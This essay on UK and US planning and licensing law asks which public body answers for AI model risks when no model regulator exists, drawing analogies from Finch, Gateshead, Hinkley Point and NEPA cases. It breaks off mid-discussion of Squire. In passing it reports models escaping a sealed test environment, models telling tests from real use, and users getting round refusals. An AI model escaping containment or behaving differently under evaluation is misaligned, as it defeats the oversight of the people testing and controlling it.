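# Who answers for AI safety when a licensing authority has no specialist regulator to rely on

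## Licensing authorities, specialist regulators and AI models

A licensing authority is a public body whose permission a facility, product or firm needs before it may operate. Examples include a council that grants planning permission for a building, an agency that allows a medical device onto the market and a financial regulator that authorises a bank. Each decides a limited question set by statute, and other bodies deal with other questions about the same activity. Many of those bodies are specialist regulators, which have legal powers and expertise over one kind of risk. A nuclear safety regulator is the usual example. A licensing authority relies on another body when it decides an application assuming that body will control a given risk.

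Licensing authorities routinely rely on specialist regulators. This becomes difficult when the risk comes from an AI model, because there may be no such regulator.

### One pub, several permissions

A new pub in England needs at least two permissions. The planning authority decides whether a pub may stand on the site at all. Under the Licensing Act 2003 a licensing committee, usually of the same council, decides who may sell alcohol there and on what terms. (The Act keeps the words "licensing authority" for the alcohol side alone; in the wider sense, the planning authority is one too.)

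Planning and licensing decisions do not bind each other. In its *Revised Guidance issued under section 182 of the Licensing Act 2003* (2025), the Home Office says councils should keep planning, building control and alcohol licensing properly separate to avoid duplication and inefficiency. Premises must comply with both their planning permission and their alcohol licence. Local Government Lawyer's *Licensing and planning* describes a case in which premises have planning permission to open until 10pm and an alcohol licence until 11pm. They must close at 10pm, and the owner risks prosecution under planning law if they stay open later.

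The split is partly practical, since a planning officer knows about land and traffic, a police officer knows about disorder, and it would be wasteful for each to redo the other's work. But the law also limits what each body may do. The alcohol committee has four statutory aims: preventing crime and disorder, public safety, preventing public nuisance, and protecting children from harm. The Home Office reads "public safety" in the Act as the physical safety of people using the premises, and considers public health a matter for other legislation. So a committee may attach a condition about first aiders or overcrowding, but not one intended to reduce liver disease in the town, however good the evidence. It also should not write conditions that repeat duties the owner already has under other laws.

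The bodies still depend on one another. Francis Taylor Building's *Gateshead Revisited* (2023), a planning barrister's commentary, gives the example of a pub next to a school. Preventing sales to under-age drinkers is a matter for alcohol licensing, but whether those sales are prevented may well affect whether the site is suitable for a pub. The planning authority therefore needs a view on conduct it doesn't police, and English law lets it assume, within limits, that a separate system of control will work properly.

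The pub is an easy case because each serious risk is already another body's responsibility. Statutes cover fire, noise, and health and safety at work, and the Security Industry Authority makes sure door staff hold licences. An official who sets one of these risks aside can name the body that will deal with it.

### Four layers at which someone can control an AI risk

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that firms build into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the AI system. The model is the program that turns inputs into outputs. The system is a usable product or service that combines one or more models with an interface, tools and safeguards such as content filters.

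Suppose a firm sells clinics an assistant that reads patients' messages and sorts them by urgency. The firm rents access to the underlying model from a large developer, which runs it on its own machines in a data centre. A public body could intervene at four points in this chain.

Developers need data centres to train and run AI models, and data centres need planning permission or its equivalent. The authority that grants it typically considers land use and the effect on the neighbourhood. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that New York's governor has imposed a one-year moratorium on data-centre permits. A measure like that limits new computing capacity for good and bad models alike. The authority also cannot know at the time of the application which models a data centre will eventually run, because the building will stand for decades and its models may change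 several times a year.

The developer of an AI model chooses the training data, trains the model to refuse certain requests, tests it, and decides when to release it and to whom. Public supervision of these decisions is new. The European Union's AI Act places duties directly on the providers of general-purpose models, and most of those duties stay with the original provider when another firm uses the model without modifying it, according to Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*. The United Kingdom has no regulator specifically for models, and its government wants international agreement before it legislates, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

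At the system layer, the firm that sells the clinic assistant writes the model's instructions, connects it to the appointment book and adds its own filters. Hacker and Holweg rank such changes. The lowest are the wording of prompts and simple settings, such as how random the answers are. Higher up, the firm can have the model draw its answers from a chosen set of documents, or train it further on the firm's own data (fine-tuning). The public body at this layer is typically a product regulator. For the clinic assistant, it would be the medical-device regulator if the product counts as a medical device.

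The clinic decides how the assistant is used, including which patients' messages go through it and whether a nurse reads them as well. That use is supervised by the user's own regulator, which is a health inspectorate for clinics and the Financial Conduct Authority for British banks and insurers. British policy has relied on this kind of supervision. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, quotes a minister describing the approach as regulating AI systems "at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors". The Financial Conduct Authority's recent review of powerful models with cyber capabilities shows what such a regulator looks for. According to a summary by the law firm TLT (2026), the benefit a firm gets depends on its governance, controls and human oversight, and not on which model it has picked. That is a sensible finding for a body that supervises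 firms, but it also means that the regulator focuses on the firm and takes the model as given.

### Misuse and loss of control

Some AI risks arise at the system and use layers. If the clinic assistant ranks a sprained ankle above chest pain, the firm that built it and the clinic that relied on it are the ones to ask about the error. Other risks are model-level risks, which come from what the model can do or tends to do, whichever product it is in. Two of these model-level risks matter most.

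Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm. For example, a thief might have a model search a bank's software for a flaw and then write code to exploit it. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. They also report that in one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is much less clear how often attacks succeed because of AI, since there is little systematic data on AI-related harm.

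Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised, in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. According to Faegre Drinker, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models, one unreleased, had broken out of a sealed environment during a security evaluation, an event the company called unprecedented. Nobody was misusing the models at the time.

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" more narrowly, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. The July incident would probably not meet their definition either, because OpenAI could still shut its models down. The wider definition is more useful to a licensing authority, because a system that escapes for a few days can do serious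 damage to third parties even if its operator regains control.

### Why a check on one product can miss them

If the medical-device regulator carefully examines the clinic assistant and approves it, the public learns a good deal about the assistant but little about misuse or loss of control.

The same model serves many products. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most firms adapt an existing one. Instead of the clinic assistant, the thief in the example could use the developer's own chat service or another company's coding tool that runs on the same model, so a refusal by the device regulator would not have hindered him. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can download and run the model themselves, and nobody can recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues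 also note that several agents with the same base model may fail together, though they add that evidence of this in deployed systems is limited. A regulator that looks at products one at a time is badly placed to notice such shared failures.

The developer sets the main safeguards. If someone finds a wording that gets round the model's refusals, the firm behind the assistant can block that wording in its own product, but it cannot retrain the underlying model and may not know how the developer trained it. The developer can also change the model after the regulator has approved the product. Ritchie says the state can ask the developers once for a model that resists such tricks, or ask the intermediaries thousands of times, although they have neither the expertise nor the means to deliver it.

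In the essay campaigning for a model regulator, Ritchie goes too far by claiming that only developers can mitigate these harms, because the risk also depends heavily on what a system can reach. Bengio and colleagues list three features of a system's surroundings that affect loss of control, namely how critical the processes it touches are, what resources it can access, and what it has permission to do. An assistant that can only read and sort messages has few ways to cause trouble, whatever its model's tendencies, but the same model has many more if it can rent computers and run code. Hacker and Holweg likewise treat any output as the joint work of the developer and the firm that customised the model, with the firm's share growing as it changes more. A product regulator can therefore reduce the risk of loss of control by insisting on narrow permissions, though only for the product it is assessing.

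Under medical-device law, the regulator assesses a product for the purpose its manufacturer declares. The examiners will want to know whether the assistant spots the signs of a stroke, and whether it does so as well for older patients as for younger ones. They have no reason to find out whether the underlying model could write malicious software, or whether it tries to get round restrictions when it has a long task and internet access. Hacker and Holweg propose dividing the testing this way. The developer would test the base model in a generic environment against standard benchmarks, and the customising firm would test the adapted version in its intended setting. They argue that full coverage requires both. On that reasoning, a product regulator that sees only the customising firm's tests has half the evidence, and somebody else has to check the developer's tests.

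The device regulator could not easily fill this gap by itself, because testing a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities is hard even for specialists. Bengio and colleagues found that test results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. The regulator's staff are experts in medical equipment, so it would have to build a new discipline to do this testing properly. Its statute might not allow it to act on the results, just as the alcohol committee is not allowed to act on liver disease.

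### Somebody else's concern

Each authority in the chain may reasonably assume that someone else is responsible for the model. The planning authority approves the data centre on land, noise and traffic grounds, and assumes that people with technical knowledge are watching what runs on the machines. The device regulator tests the assistant for its declared purpose and takes the developer's work on the base model as given. The health inspectorate checks whether the clinic is using the approved device properly. The developer may say that it cannot answer for every product its customers build. None of these bodies is being careless. Each is doing roughly what the planning officer does when she leaves the sale of drink to the alcohol committee, but she can name the committee, look up its powers and check that it meets. If no regulator is responsible for the model, no public body has decided whether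 the risk of misuse or loss of control is acceptable, even though the file on each permission may look complete.

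## Whether a risk from the model belongs in the licensing decision

A licensing authority needs to know who controls a risk only if it may take that risk into account. An alcohol licensing committee can't consider liver disease, so it doesn't have to find out who is dealing with the disease. If a planning authority likewise can't consider the dangers of an AI model, it can lawfully approve a data centre without mentioning them. Its decision would be the same whether or not another body was controlling those dangers.

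English courts distinguish between matters that a statute requires an authority to consider, matters that it forbids the authority to consider, and matters that the authority may choose to consider. A decision is open to challenge if it leaves out a required matter or relies on a forbidden one. Where the authority has a choice, courts interfere only if it chose irrationally. The questions about model-level risk are therefore whether a planning authority may consider it and whether it must.

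### What a planning authority may consider

The Town and Country Planning Act 1990 requires a planning authority to have regard to its development plan, which sets out local policy on land use, and to "any other material considerations". The Act does not define that phrase, but the courts have held that a consideration is material if it serves a planning purpose and relates fairly and reasonably to the proposed development. Judges decide whether a consideration is material, and the authority then decides how much weight to give it, which may be none.

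The test excludes some things that local people care about a lot. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that a wind-turbine developer's promise to pay part of its turnover into a community fund was not material, because the payment had nothing to do with the use of the land. An AI developer's promise to a council to test its models carefully might face the same objection. Planning law covers what happens on a site and its consequences, and it treats a data centre much the same whether the servers store photographs or train a model.

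However, harm can be material even if it happens far away. A council may weigh an oil well's contribution to global warming, and it may count a wind farm's clean electricity in the project's favour.

### The duty to assess environmental effects

For larger projects, the law makes some considerations compulsory. The Town and Country Planning (Environmental Impact Assessment) Regulations 2017 bar a planning authority from permitting a project that is likely to have significant effects on the environment until somebody has assessed those effects. Some projects, such as oil refineries and large power stations, always require assessment. For many others, the authority first decides whether significant effects are likely.

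The developer writes an environmental statement, the public comments on it, and the authority reaches a reasoned conclusion before it decides. The authority may still approve a project that will do serious harm, but it must do so knowingly.

The leading case on how far the duty reaches is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). A company wanted to keep two oil wells at Horse Hill in Surrey, drill four more and pump oil for 20 years, perhaps 3.3 million tonnes in all. The county council advised it to assess how the oil it produced would affect the climate, but the company counted only the gases that would escape within the site boundary. It argued that the oil would be burned elsewhere, outside the site operators' control, and that other regulatory regimes covered the downstream processes and the council could assume they would work. The council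 accepted this and granted permission in September 2019.

Sarah Finch, who lived nearby, challenged the decision on behalf of a local campaign group. The High Court held that emissions from burning the refined oil could not legally count as effects of the well. A majority of the Court of Appeal thought that councils could reasonably decide either way whether they counted. The Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the council had acted unlawfully by granting permission without assessing those emissions.

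#### Causation

Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, treated the dispute as one about causation and described several tests of different strengths. A weak one asks whether the harm would have happened without the project. A stricter one comes from a case in which an unknown person opened a tap on a tank and diesel ran into a river. The House of Lords held that the tank's owner had still caused the pollution, because the stranger's act was an ordinary occurrence rather than an extraordinary one. The strictest test requires the project to be both necessary and sufficient for the harm.

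Horse Hill passed even the strictest test, because all sides agreed that the extracted oil would inevitably be refined and burned. The majority therefore did not have to decide how weak a connection would be enough, which leaves much room for argument in any less clear case.

#### Likely effects that someone can assess

The duty covers only likely effects, and only those "capable of meaningful assessment". Lord Leggatt did not set a probability threshold for "likely", and said that one guide's figure of 66% or more was arguably too strict. But there must be enough evidence to support a reasoned conclusion, and "conjecture and speculation have no place in the [environmental impact assessment] process". He added that having too little evidence to call an event likely is different from judging it unlikely.

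A council officer multiplied 3.3 million tonnes of oil by 3.22 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne and got 10.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The company had left out this figure, which was about 75 times larger than the 140,958 tonnes it reported for the site itself and described as negligible.

The High Court judge had worried that if a decision on an oil well had to take account of the burning of its oil, a decision on a steelworks might have to take account of every car made from its steel. Lord Leggatt thought this fear was misplaced. Steel has many uses, its effects depend on "innumerable decisions" by other people, and nobody could make a meaningful estimate of them when the steelworks applies for permission. A factory that makes a small aircraft part may also contribute too little for the aircraft's emissions to count as effects of the factory.

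#### Assuming that other regimes will work

Under national planning policy, councils were to assume that separate pollution controls would operate effectively. The majority held that the council was clearly wrong in law to leave the emissions out of the assessment for this reason. An authority may assume that another regime will reduce a harm, but the assessment must still describe the harm and the measures expected to reduce it, so that the public can see the assumption and comment on it. In any case, nobody in the litigation had identified a regime that would prevent or reduce these emissions.

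#### The dissent

Lord Sales, with whom Lord Richards agreed, thought that emissions from using the oil were too remote to be effects "of the project". His main concern was who should decide. Governments set climate policy nationally, through carbon budgets and international agreements, and he described these emissions as one of the "big picture" issues that a local council cannot sensibly address. In his view, a council that refused permission because of information about the emissions would be second-guessing the government, and gathering the information would waste everyone's money if the council could not properly use it.

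Lord Leggatt replied that this was the wrong way round. If a county council really could not carry out an adequate assessment, the United Kingdom should set up a different procedure, nationally if necessary. National policy could influence the final decision without narrowing the assessment that comes before it.

According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, all five judges did agree that councils could not reasonably give opposite answers on whether the emissions were effects of the project.

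Lawyers are still working out what this means for other industries. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Latest on Scope 3 Emissions* (2025) considers energy, infrastructure and agriculture as well as oil and gas. Mondaq's *Administrative Court Reaffirms Environmental Assessment Duties Post Finch* describes a dispute over a unit for 200,000 chickens that would produce 3,600 tonnes of manure a year. The legal questions were again causation and whether anyone could meaningfully assess the manure's effects on rivers and habitats.

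### From an oil well to a data centre

None of these cases concerned AI, so applying them to a data centre is an argument by analogy. Some effects of a data centre raise no difficulty. An assessor can estimate its electricity use and the resulting emissions in much the same way as the officer did for Horse Hill. The models are harder. To show that a council *must* assess misuse or loss of control before it permits a data centre for AI training, an objector would have to establish that:

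- the harm is an effect on the environment, as the Regulations use that word;
- the data centre would cause it;
- it is likely;
- the council could assess it in a meaningful way.

Under the Regulations, the environment includes population and human health as well as water and climate. An attacker who used a model to disable a water treatment works could affect all of these except the climate, but one who used the same model to empty bank accounts would probably affect none of them. So even a successful argument for considering misuse in the licensing decision would cover only some kinds of misuse.

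The objector's argument on causation is stronger than one might expect. Developers cannot train large models without data centres. The diesel case shows that a stranger's deliberate act need not break the chain of causation if acts of that kind are ordinary, and the criminal use of AI that Bengio and colleagues report may already be common enough to count as ordinary. The courts have also counted harm that third parties cause on land belonging to others, as in *Squire*, which concerned the spreading of poultry manure.

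Manure, however, is meant to be spread, and oil is meant to be burned. Lord Leggatt relied on the fact that everyone expected and intended the oil to be refined. Misuse is by definition not what the developer intends, and an operator does not intend to lose control. Many separate choices also lie between the building and the harm: which developer rents the machines, what it trains, what safeguards it adds, whom it lets in, and what those people do. The case therefore looks much more like steel than oil.

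Another possibility is that the developer would train the same model somewhere else. The oil company might have made a similar argument about demand for oil, but Lord Leggatt cited a United Nations report which found that each barrel left in the ground in one region means 0.2 to 0.6 fewer barrels burned worldwide. An objector to a data centre would want a comparable estimate for computing capacity.

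I think the argument for a duty is weakest on likelihood and assessment. A severe incident somewhere in the world might be likely over the next decade without being likely to come from models trained at one site in Buckinghamshire. In a case brought by the Irish heritage body An Taisce, the Court of Appeal had already accepted that very remote risks of a nuclear accident can fall outside the duty. AI also has no equivalent of the 3.22 conversion factor, so the council could not calculate an expected number of attacks from megawatts of computing. It would also be judging models that do not exist yet.

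The objector has a stronger case if the applicant is an AI developer that has said it will train its next model at the site and has published worrying test results for its current one. That removes much of the uncertainty about what the building is for. The council would still not know what strangers or the model will do, and would struggle to reach a reasoned conclusion about it.

One case Lord Leggatt discussed suggests how courts might handle a risk from the model. The Irish Supreme Court considered a cheese factory that would take 450 million litres of milk a year, about 4.5% of the national supply. The judges accepted that this demand might encourage farmers to keep more cows, but found the link too "elusive, contingent and speculative" to require assessment. A data centre that adds to the world's supply of computing has a rather similar relationship to the models that developers later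 build.

The Norwegian case is less helpful to the developer. In 2020 Norway's Supreme Court allowed the government to open part of the Barents Sea to oil companies without assessing the emissions from burning any oil they found. Nobody yet knew whether there was oil there, and the companies would need a further consent, normally with its own assessment, before they extracted any. An AI model trained in Britain needs no such later consent, so a council that waits until the facts are clearer may never consider the risk at all. That is a serious weakness in the system of permissions, but it does not make the harm any easier to assess when the council decides, so it probably does not create a duty to assess it.

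Whether the council *may* consider the risk is less clear. The majority's willingness to count distant climate harm supports the view that it may. But the council would need to tie the risk to this use of this land. If it refused because it thought AI was dangerous in general, it would invite the complaint Lord Sales made, that a local body was making national policy.

*Finch* restricts the reasons a council can give for leaving the models out of its decision. Leaving them out is fairly defensible if the council finds the causal link too weak or the evidence too thin, but not if it accepts that the harm is a likely effect of the project and relies on other regulators to deal with it. Nor should its report describe the risk as insignificant when the council has been unable to judge it.

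### Major accidents and public fear

An objector might instead rely on regulation 4(4) of the 2017 Regulations, which extends the assessment to significant effects that arise from a project's vulnerability to major accidents or disasters. IEMA, the professional body for environmental assessors, describes a major accident as an event that threatens serious harm to health, welfare or the environment and is too big for the developer and its contractors to manage with their own resources. IEMA gives terrorism as an example of an external hazard.

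This plainly covers some dangers at a data centre, such as a flood that releases fuel from the backup generators. Loss of control also fits parts of IEMA's description, since an AI system that escaped and shut down hospital equipment would threaten health and could overwhelm its operator. But the duty concerns the project's vulnerability to an accident, and Lord Sales read the underlying directive as dealing with the effects a project may produce if an accident or disaster strikes it. On that reading, a raid on the building to steal a model's weights fits better than a model that behaves unexpectedly, although the council would still have to show that the theft could be expected to have significant environmental effects.

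Another IEMA page says it is unclear which situations the duty is meant to cover, even for ordinary projects. Developers are advised that they can reuse information gathered for other regulators, which the page says implies that the drafters expected separate legislation to cover accidents this serious already. Model-level risk is awkward because such legislation may not cover it.

Local people may be frightened whatever the experts conclude, and English law allows decision-makers to give that fear some weight. In the *Gateshead* incinerator case, the Court of Appeal accepted that public concern is a material consideration but said it cannot be conclusive if it is unjustified. A later ruling about a chemical waste plant at Newport went a little further, accepting that fear could on rare occasions support a refusal even without proof of danger.

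Fear of a waste plant depends on where it is, because the people next door expect to breathe the fumes. Someone who fears that an AI model will help terrorists has no more reason to fear it in the next street than on another continent. A council should record such objections, but it would struggle to explain why they counted against a particular site.

### The American approach

The United States has a similar assessment law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). It applies to federal agencies, so it covers a data centre only if the project needs something like federal land, money or a permit. American courts have put much more emphasis than *Finch* did on what the deciding agency has the power to do.

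*Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004) arose when the President decided to let Mexican lorries operate more widely in the United States. A federal safety agency wrote rules for them without assessing the pollution from the extra traffic. The Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to assess the lorries' emissions, because it had no authority to keep out those that met the safety requirements. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* states the rule that an agency need not analyse effects it has no authority to prevent.

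The Supreme Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025; summarised by SCOTUSblog and the Environmental Law Reporter). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah's oil-producing Uinta Basin. The appeal court said that the board should have looked harder at the drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, holding that the board did not have to consider the effects of upstream and downstream projects separate from the railway in time or place, and that courts must give agencies substantial deference on such matters. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, read the decision as also excluding effects outside the agency's control.

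Justice Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, reached the same result on narrower grounds. In her view, the board was not responsible for the consequences of the oil because its own statute did not let it refuse the railway over them. The same reasoning stops the alcohol committee from considering liver disease. In *Finch*, decided less than a year earlier, the majority gave very little weight to the argument that the council lacked the standing to deal with emissions from oil.

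By analogy, a federal agency that grants a data centre a right of way across public land could leave risks from the models out of its decision under either American approach. The agency has no power over how developers train the models, and most misuse would happen elsewhere and years later.

The agency's position would be different if it had power over the hazard. Two appeal courts have disagreed about whether an agency with that power must consider the risk of a deliberate attack. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), a power company wanted to store spent nuclear fuel at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The Commission refused to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. It said, among other things, that an attack was too far removed from the expected consequences of the licence, and that nobody could quantify the risk. The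 Ninth Circuit found these reasons inadequate. It held that the Commission's considerable efforts to defend nuclear sites against terrorists were inconsistent with its claim that an attack was remote and speculative, and that the Commission could assess a risk without quantifying it. The court also held that *Public Citizen* did not excuse the Commission, because the Commission had the power to act on what it learned.

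The Third Circuit disagreed in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009), a case about renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek reactor. It held that a terrorist's independent act would break the causal chain between the renewal and any harm. New Jersey feared an attack from the air, and the Commission did not control the airspace. The court also found that the Commission had already studied sabotage in general terms and concluded that it would do no more damage than the severe accidents the Commission had assessed.

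If Congress gave an agency the power to license AI models, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would favour assessing misuse, since developers and governments already spend money to prevent it. The Third Circuit's reasoning would favour leaving misuse out, because the attacker makes his own choice. That argument is much weaker for loss of control, where there may be no attacker. After *Seven County*, a court might well defer to the agency's decision either way.

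American law also gives less weight to fear. When the Commission considered restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, residents said the prospect was damaging their mental health. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that NEPA did not require the Commission to assess this harm, because it came from the perception of a risk and was too far removed from any change in the physical environment.

### When the model is part of the product

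A product regulator, by contrast, approves the model's behaviour as part of the product. If the model behind the clinic assistant misjudges symptoms, the device is unsafe, and the regulator can reach that conclusion without a theory of indirect effects.

The statute still limits which risks belong in the decision. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to address risks from a device's intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". That phrase covers, for example, a patient who treats a triage tool as a doctor. It could also cover a patient who types something to trick the tool into moving them up the queue, if the manufacturer should have foreseen it. It does not obviously cover a thief who uses the same model through another product.

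Similarly, only some loss-of-control risks belong in the licensing decision. If the assistant can change appointments, the regulator has good reason to ask whether it might cancel them without authority. Whether the underlying model would try to escape from a research laboratory is a question about a different system. It is relevant to the device licence only if the answer helps predict how the model will behave in the clinic.

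## When a licensing authority may rely on another regulator

A risk can be relevant to a licensing decision even if the authority doesn't have to control it. English courts have let planning authorities approve an incinerator, an oil well and a nuclear power station while leaving specialist regulators to control much of the hazard. But they have also quashed permissions where a council left a hazard to a regulator that had no power over it. These cases concern pollution, wildlife and nuclear safety, so they can inform decisions about AI only by analogy.

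National planning policy favours relying on other regulators. Under paragraph 201 of the National Planning Policy Framework (the December 2024 text), where separate pollution controls cover a project's processes or emissions, a planning authority "should assume that these regimes will operate effectively". The High Court judge Fordham (2025) quoted this rule in *Alison Caffyn, R (on the application of) v Shropshire Council*, a case about a chicken farm. The rule's paragraph number changes between versions (it was 122 in 2014), so a council should check which version is in force when it decides.

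The assumption is policy, not statute, so an authority must consider it but may depart from it for good reason. It is also about pollution control, so a council that relied on it to assume somebody was controlling the dangers of AI models would be going beyond the text. Since *Finch*, a council cannot use the assumption to leave an effect out of an environmental assessment that the law requires.

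### The Gateshead incinerator

Northumbrian Water Group wanted to burn clinical waste on part of a disused sewage works near Gateshead. It needed planning permission for the building and, under the Environmental Protection Act 1990, a separate authorisation from Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Pollution to run the process. The council refused planning permission, and the company appealed to the Secretary of State for the Environment.

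An inspector, helped by a chemical assessor, held a public inquiry into a proposed incinerator. He thought it could meet the emission standards, but he recommended refusal. Nobody had good data on the existing air quality. The plant would release cadmium over farmland, although the World Health Organization recommended no increase in cadmium in rural areas. Residents feared dioxins, and there was too little practical experience of such plants to reassure them.

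The Secretary of State granted permission anyway in May 1993. The Inspectorate had not yet decided whether to authorise the process, but he was confident that its controls could deal with the emissions. The council challenged the decision in court.

The fullest statement of the rule is in the High Court's decision in *Gateshead Metropolitan Borough Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1993). Jeremy Sullivan QC, sitting as a deputy judge, held that the Secretary of State could not lawfully adopt a policy of leaving every pollution question to the Inspectorate, because planning law required him to consider pollution. But the Inspectorate's strict controls were also a material consideration, which he could take into account when judging how serious the pollution would be.

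Sullivan described a spectrum of cases rather than drawing a line between the two systems. At one end, the evidence shows that the applicant has largely solved the problem, and any reasonable person would leave the remaining details to the Inspectorate. At the other, the evidence is so damning that any reasonable person would refuse permission. In between, reasonable people may disagree. The planning decision-maker chooses, and a court steps in only if the choice is irrational.

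The incinerator was an in-between case. Apart from the cadmium, which might slightly exceed the recommended levels, the inspector's worries came from incomplete data, not evidence of harm. The Inspectorate could demand more measurements and refuse authorisation if the results were bad. Sullivan warned that the ruling was not "carte blanche" for applicants to ignore pollution and leave it to the other regime.

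The council lost again in the Court of Appeal, in *Gateshead MBC v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1994). Its best argument was that once a plant has planning permission, the Inspectorate will almost never refuse to let it run, and will instead insist on the best techniques available without excessive cost and accept whatever pollution is left. Lord Justice Glidewell replied that the Inspectorate had the power to refuse and should not let the planning permission deter it from doing so. But if the inquiry had shown that the discharges were bound to be unacceptable, so that the Inspectorate could only properly refuse, he said the Secretary of State should have refused planning permission himself rather than rely on the Inspectorate.

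The treatment of missing data matters most for AI, because a council deciding on a data centre knows little about the models it will run. *Gateshead* allows an authority to approve a project while important facts are still unknown, but only because another body could establish those facts later and stop the project if necessary. If no such body exists, nobody is responsible for answering the questions the council leaves for later.

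### Controls that have not been applied yet

In *Gateshead* the other regulator had not yet made its decision. In later cases the courts have repeatedly rejected objectors' attempts to use this to limit the rule. The objectors argued that an authority may rely on controls a regulator has already worked out but not on what it might do in future.

Cuadrilla, an oil and gas company, wanted to test the flow from an existing well at Balcombe in West Sussex. The county council received 889 objections and 9 representations in support. Its planning officer advised the committee to assume that other bodies would control the hazards. The Environment Agency was responsible for emissions and groundwater, and had already issued a permit. The Health and Safety Executive was responsible for the safety of the well, but it would examine the detailed plans only after planning permission was granted, when the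 operator notified it of the work.

In *Frack Free Balcombe Residents Association v West Sussex County Council*, Gilbart (2014) held that future control by a statutory body can be just as material as something the body has already done. He rejected the argument of the residents' barrister, David Wolfe QC, that what the Executive might do in future was irrelevant. The Executive had ample powers to act before the work began, and the committee had good evidence that the Executive would use them. Wolfe had not identified "any gap being left in the environmental controls". In the judge's view, the residents really disagreed with the regulators' standards, which was no reason to quash the council's decision.

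Gilbart also pointed out that councils very rarely revoke or modify a planning permission because they generally have to pay compensation, while the Environment Agency can change a permit without compensation when circumstances or knowledge change. That difference is a good reason to leave a fast-changing risk to a specialist regulator, and it makes planning permission a poor way to control AI models. If there were a regulator for AI models with adjustable permits, a council would have good reason to rely on it.

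#### Hinkley Point C

The government approved a new nuclear power station at Hinkley Point in Somerset in March 2013. An Taisce, the Irish heritage body, objected that the Secretary of State had relied on safety decisions that the nuclear regulator had not yet made. It lost in the High Court in 2013 and in the Court of Appeal in 2014.

Much of the work was already done. The Office for Nuclear Regulation had licensed the site. The Office and the Environment Agency had assessed the reactor design, including how it would behave in a severe accident, and the Office had formally accepted the design. Gilbart quotes the High Court judge, who saw no evidence that the risk of an accident was more than "a bare and remote possibility". Some site-specific matters remained, but the Office was confident that it could deal with them under the licence.

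Wolfe, who also acted for An Taisce, argued that the government could rely on controls a regulator had identified for a finished design, but could not assume that gaps in knowledge would be filled later merely because a regulator existed. Sullivan, by now a Lord Justice of Appeal, called the distinction unrealistic. Designing a nuclear power station takes years and costs a great deal, and few companies would finish the work without knowing that they could build the station. The planning decision-maker could grant consent if satisfied that the regulator both could and would deal with the remaining gaps.

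An AI developer could make a similar argument. It needs a data centre before it can train a large model, so it cannot show the council a finished one. After *An Taisce*, the lack of a finished model does not in itself bar the council from relying on another regulator. But at Hinkley a regulator had already licensed the site and examined the design, and only details of the design were unknown, whereas the whole model is unknown when the council considers a data centre.

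An older case, *Gillespie* (2003), is closer to the data centre example. A developer proposed to build on contaminated land, and a planning condition required it to investigate the contamination first. Until then, nobody knew what clean-up the site needed. The court held that the clean-up was too uncertain for the minister to assume it would work when he decided whether the project needed an environmental assessment. A developer that offers to test its future models and then devise suitable safeguards asks a council to make a similar assumption.

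#### A busway and some bats

An authority does not have to be certain that the other regulator will approve. In *Morge v Hampshire County Council* (2011), the council had approved a busway along an old railway line where bats lived. Disturbing the bats could be a crime unless Natural England, the wildlife regulator, licensed it. The Supreme Court rejected the Court of Appeal's view that a council must refuse planning permission if it is unsure whether Natural England would license the work.

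The Supreme Court thought this demanded too much. Lord Brown said that a council should ordinarily grant permission unless the project was both likely to break the wildlife rules and unlikely to get a licence. Natural England had withdrawn its objection, so the council could presume that the agency was satisfied. Lord Kerr dissented because he thought the council had to decide for itself whether the project would break the rules.

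One of Lord Brown's reasons was that planning permission was no longer a defence to the charge of disturbing bats, so Natural England could still have the builders prosecuted. Baroness Hale said that the case would have been different if the permission had given them a defence. A licensing authority should therefore check whether its approval would weaken the regulator it is relying on. For example, if a future statute treated a licensed AI product as lawful for all purposes, the product regulator could not safely rely on another body to prosecute dangerous behaviour.

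### Risks beyond the regulator's reach

The authorities that lost their cases had usually found a real regulator with real powers, but those powers stopped before they reached the harm.

#### Manure on the neighbour's land

In *Squire* (2019), a farmer wanted to build four large poultry sheds in Shropshire. They would produce 1,575,000 chickens and 2,322 tonnes of manure a year, according to *The interaction between planning and other regulatory controls* (2019), a commentary by barristers at No5. He planned to spread the manure on farmland, and local people objected to the smell and dust.

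The farmer had an environmental permit for the poultry operation, but 1,151 tonnes of the manure would go to other people's land, which the permit did not cover and the Environment Agency would not police. His manure management plan was not yet written, would apply only to his own land, and would deal with manure washing into water, so it offered no assurance on smell or dust.

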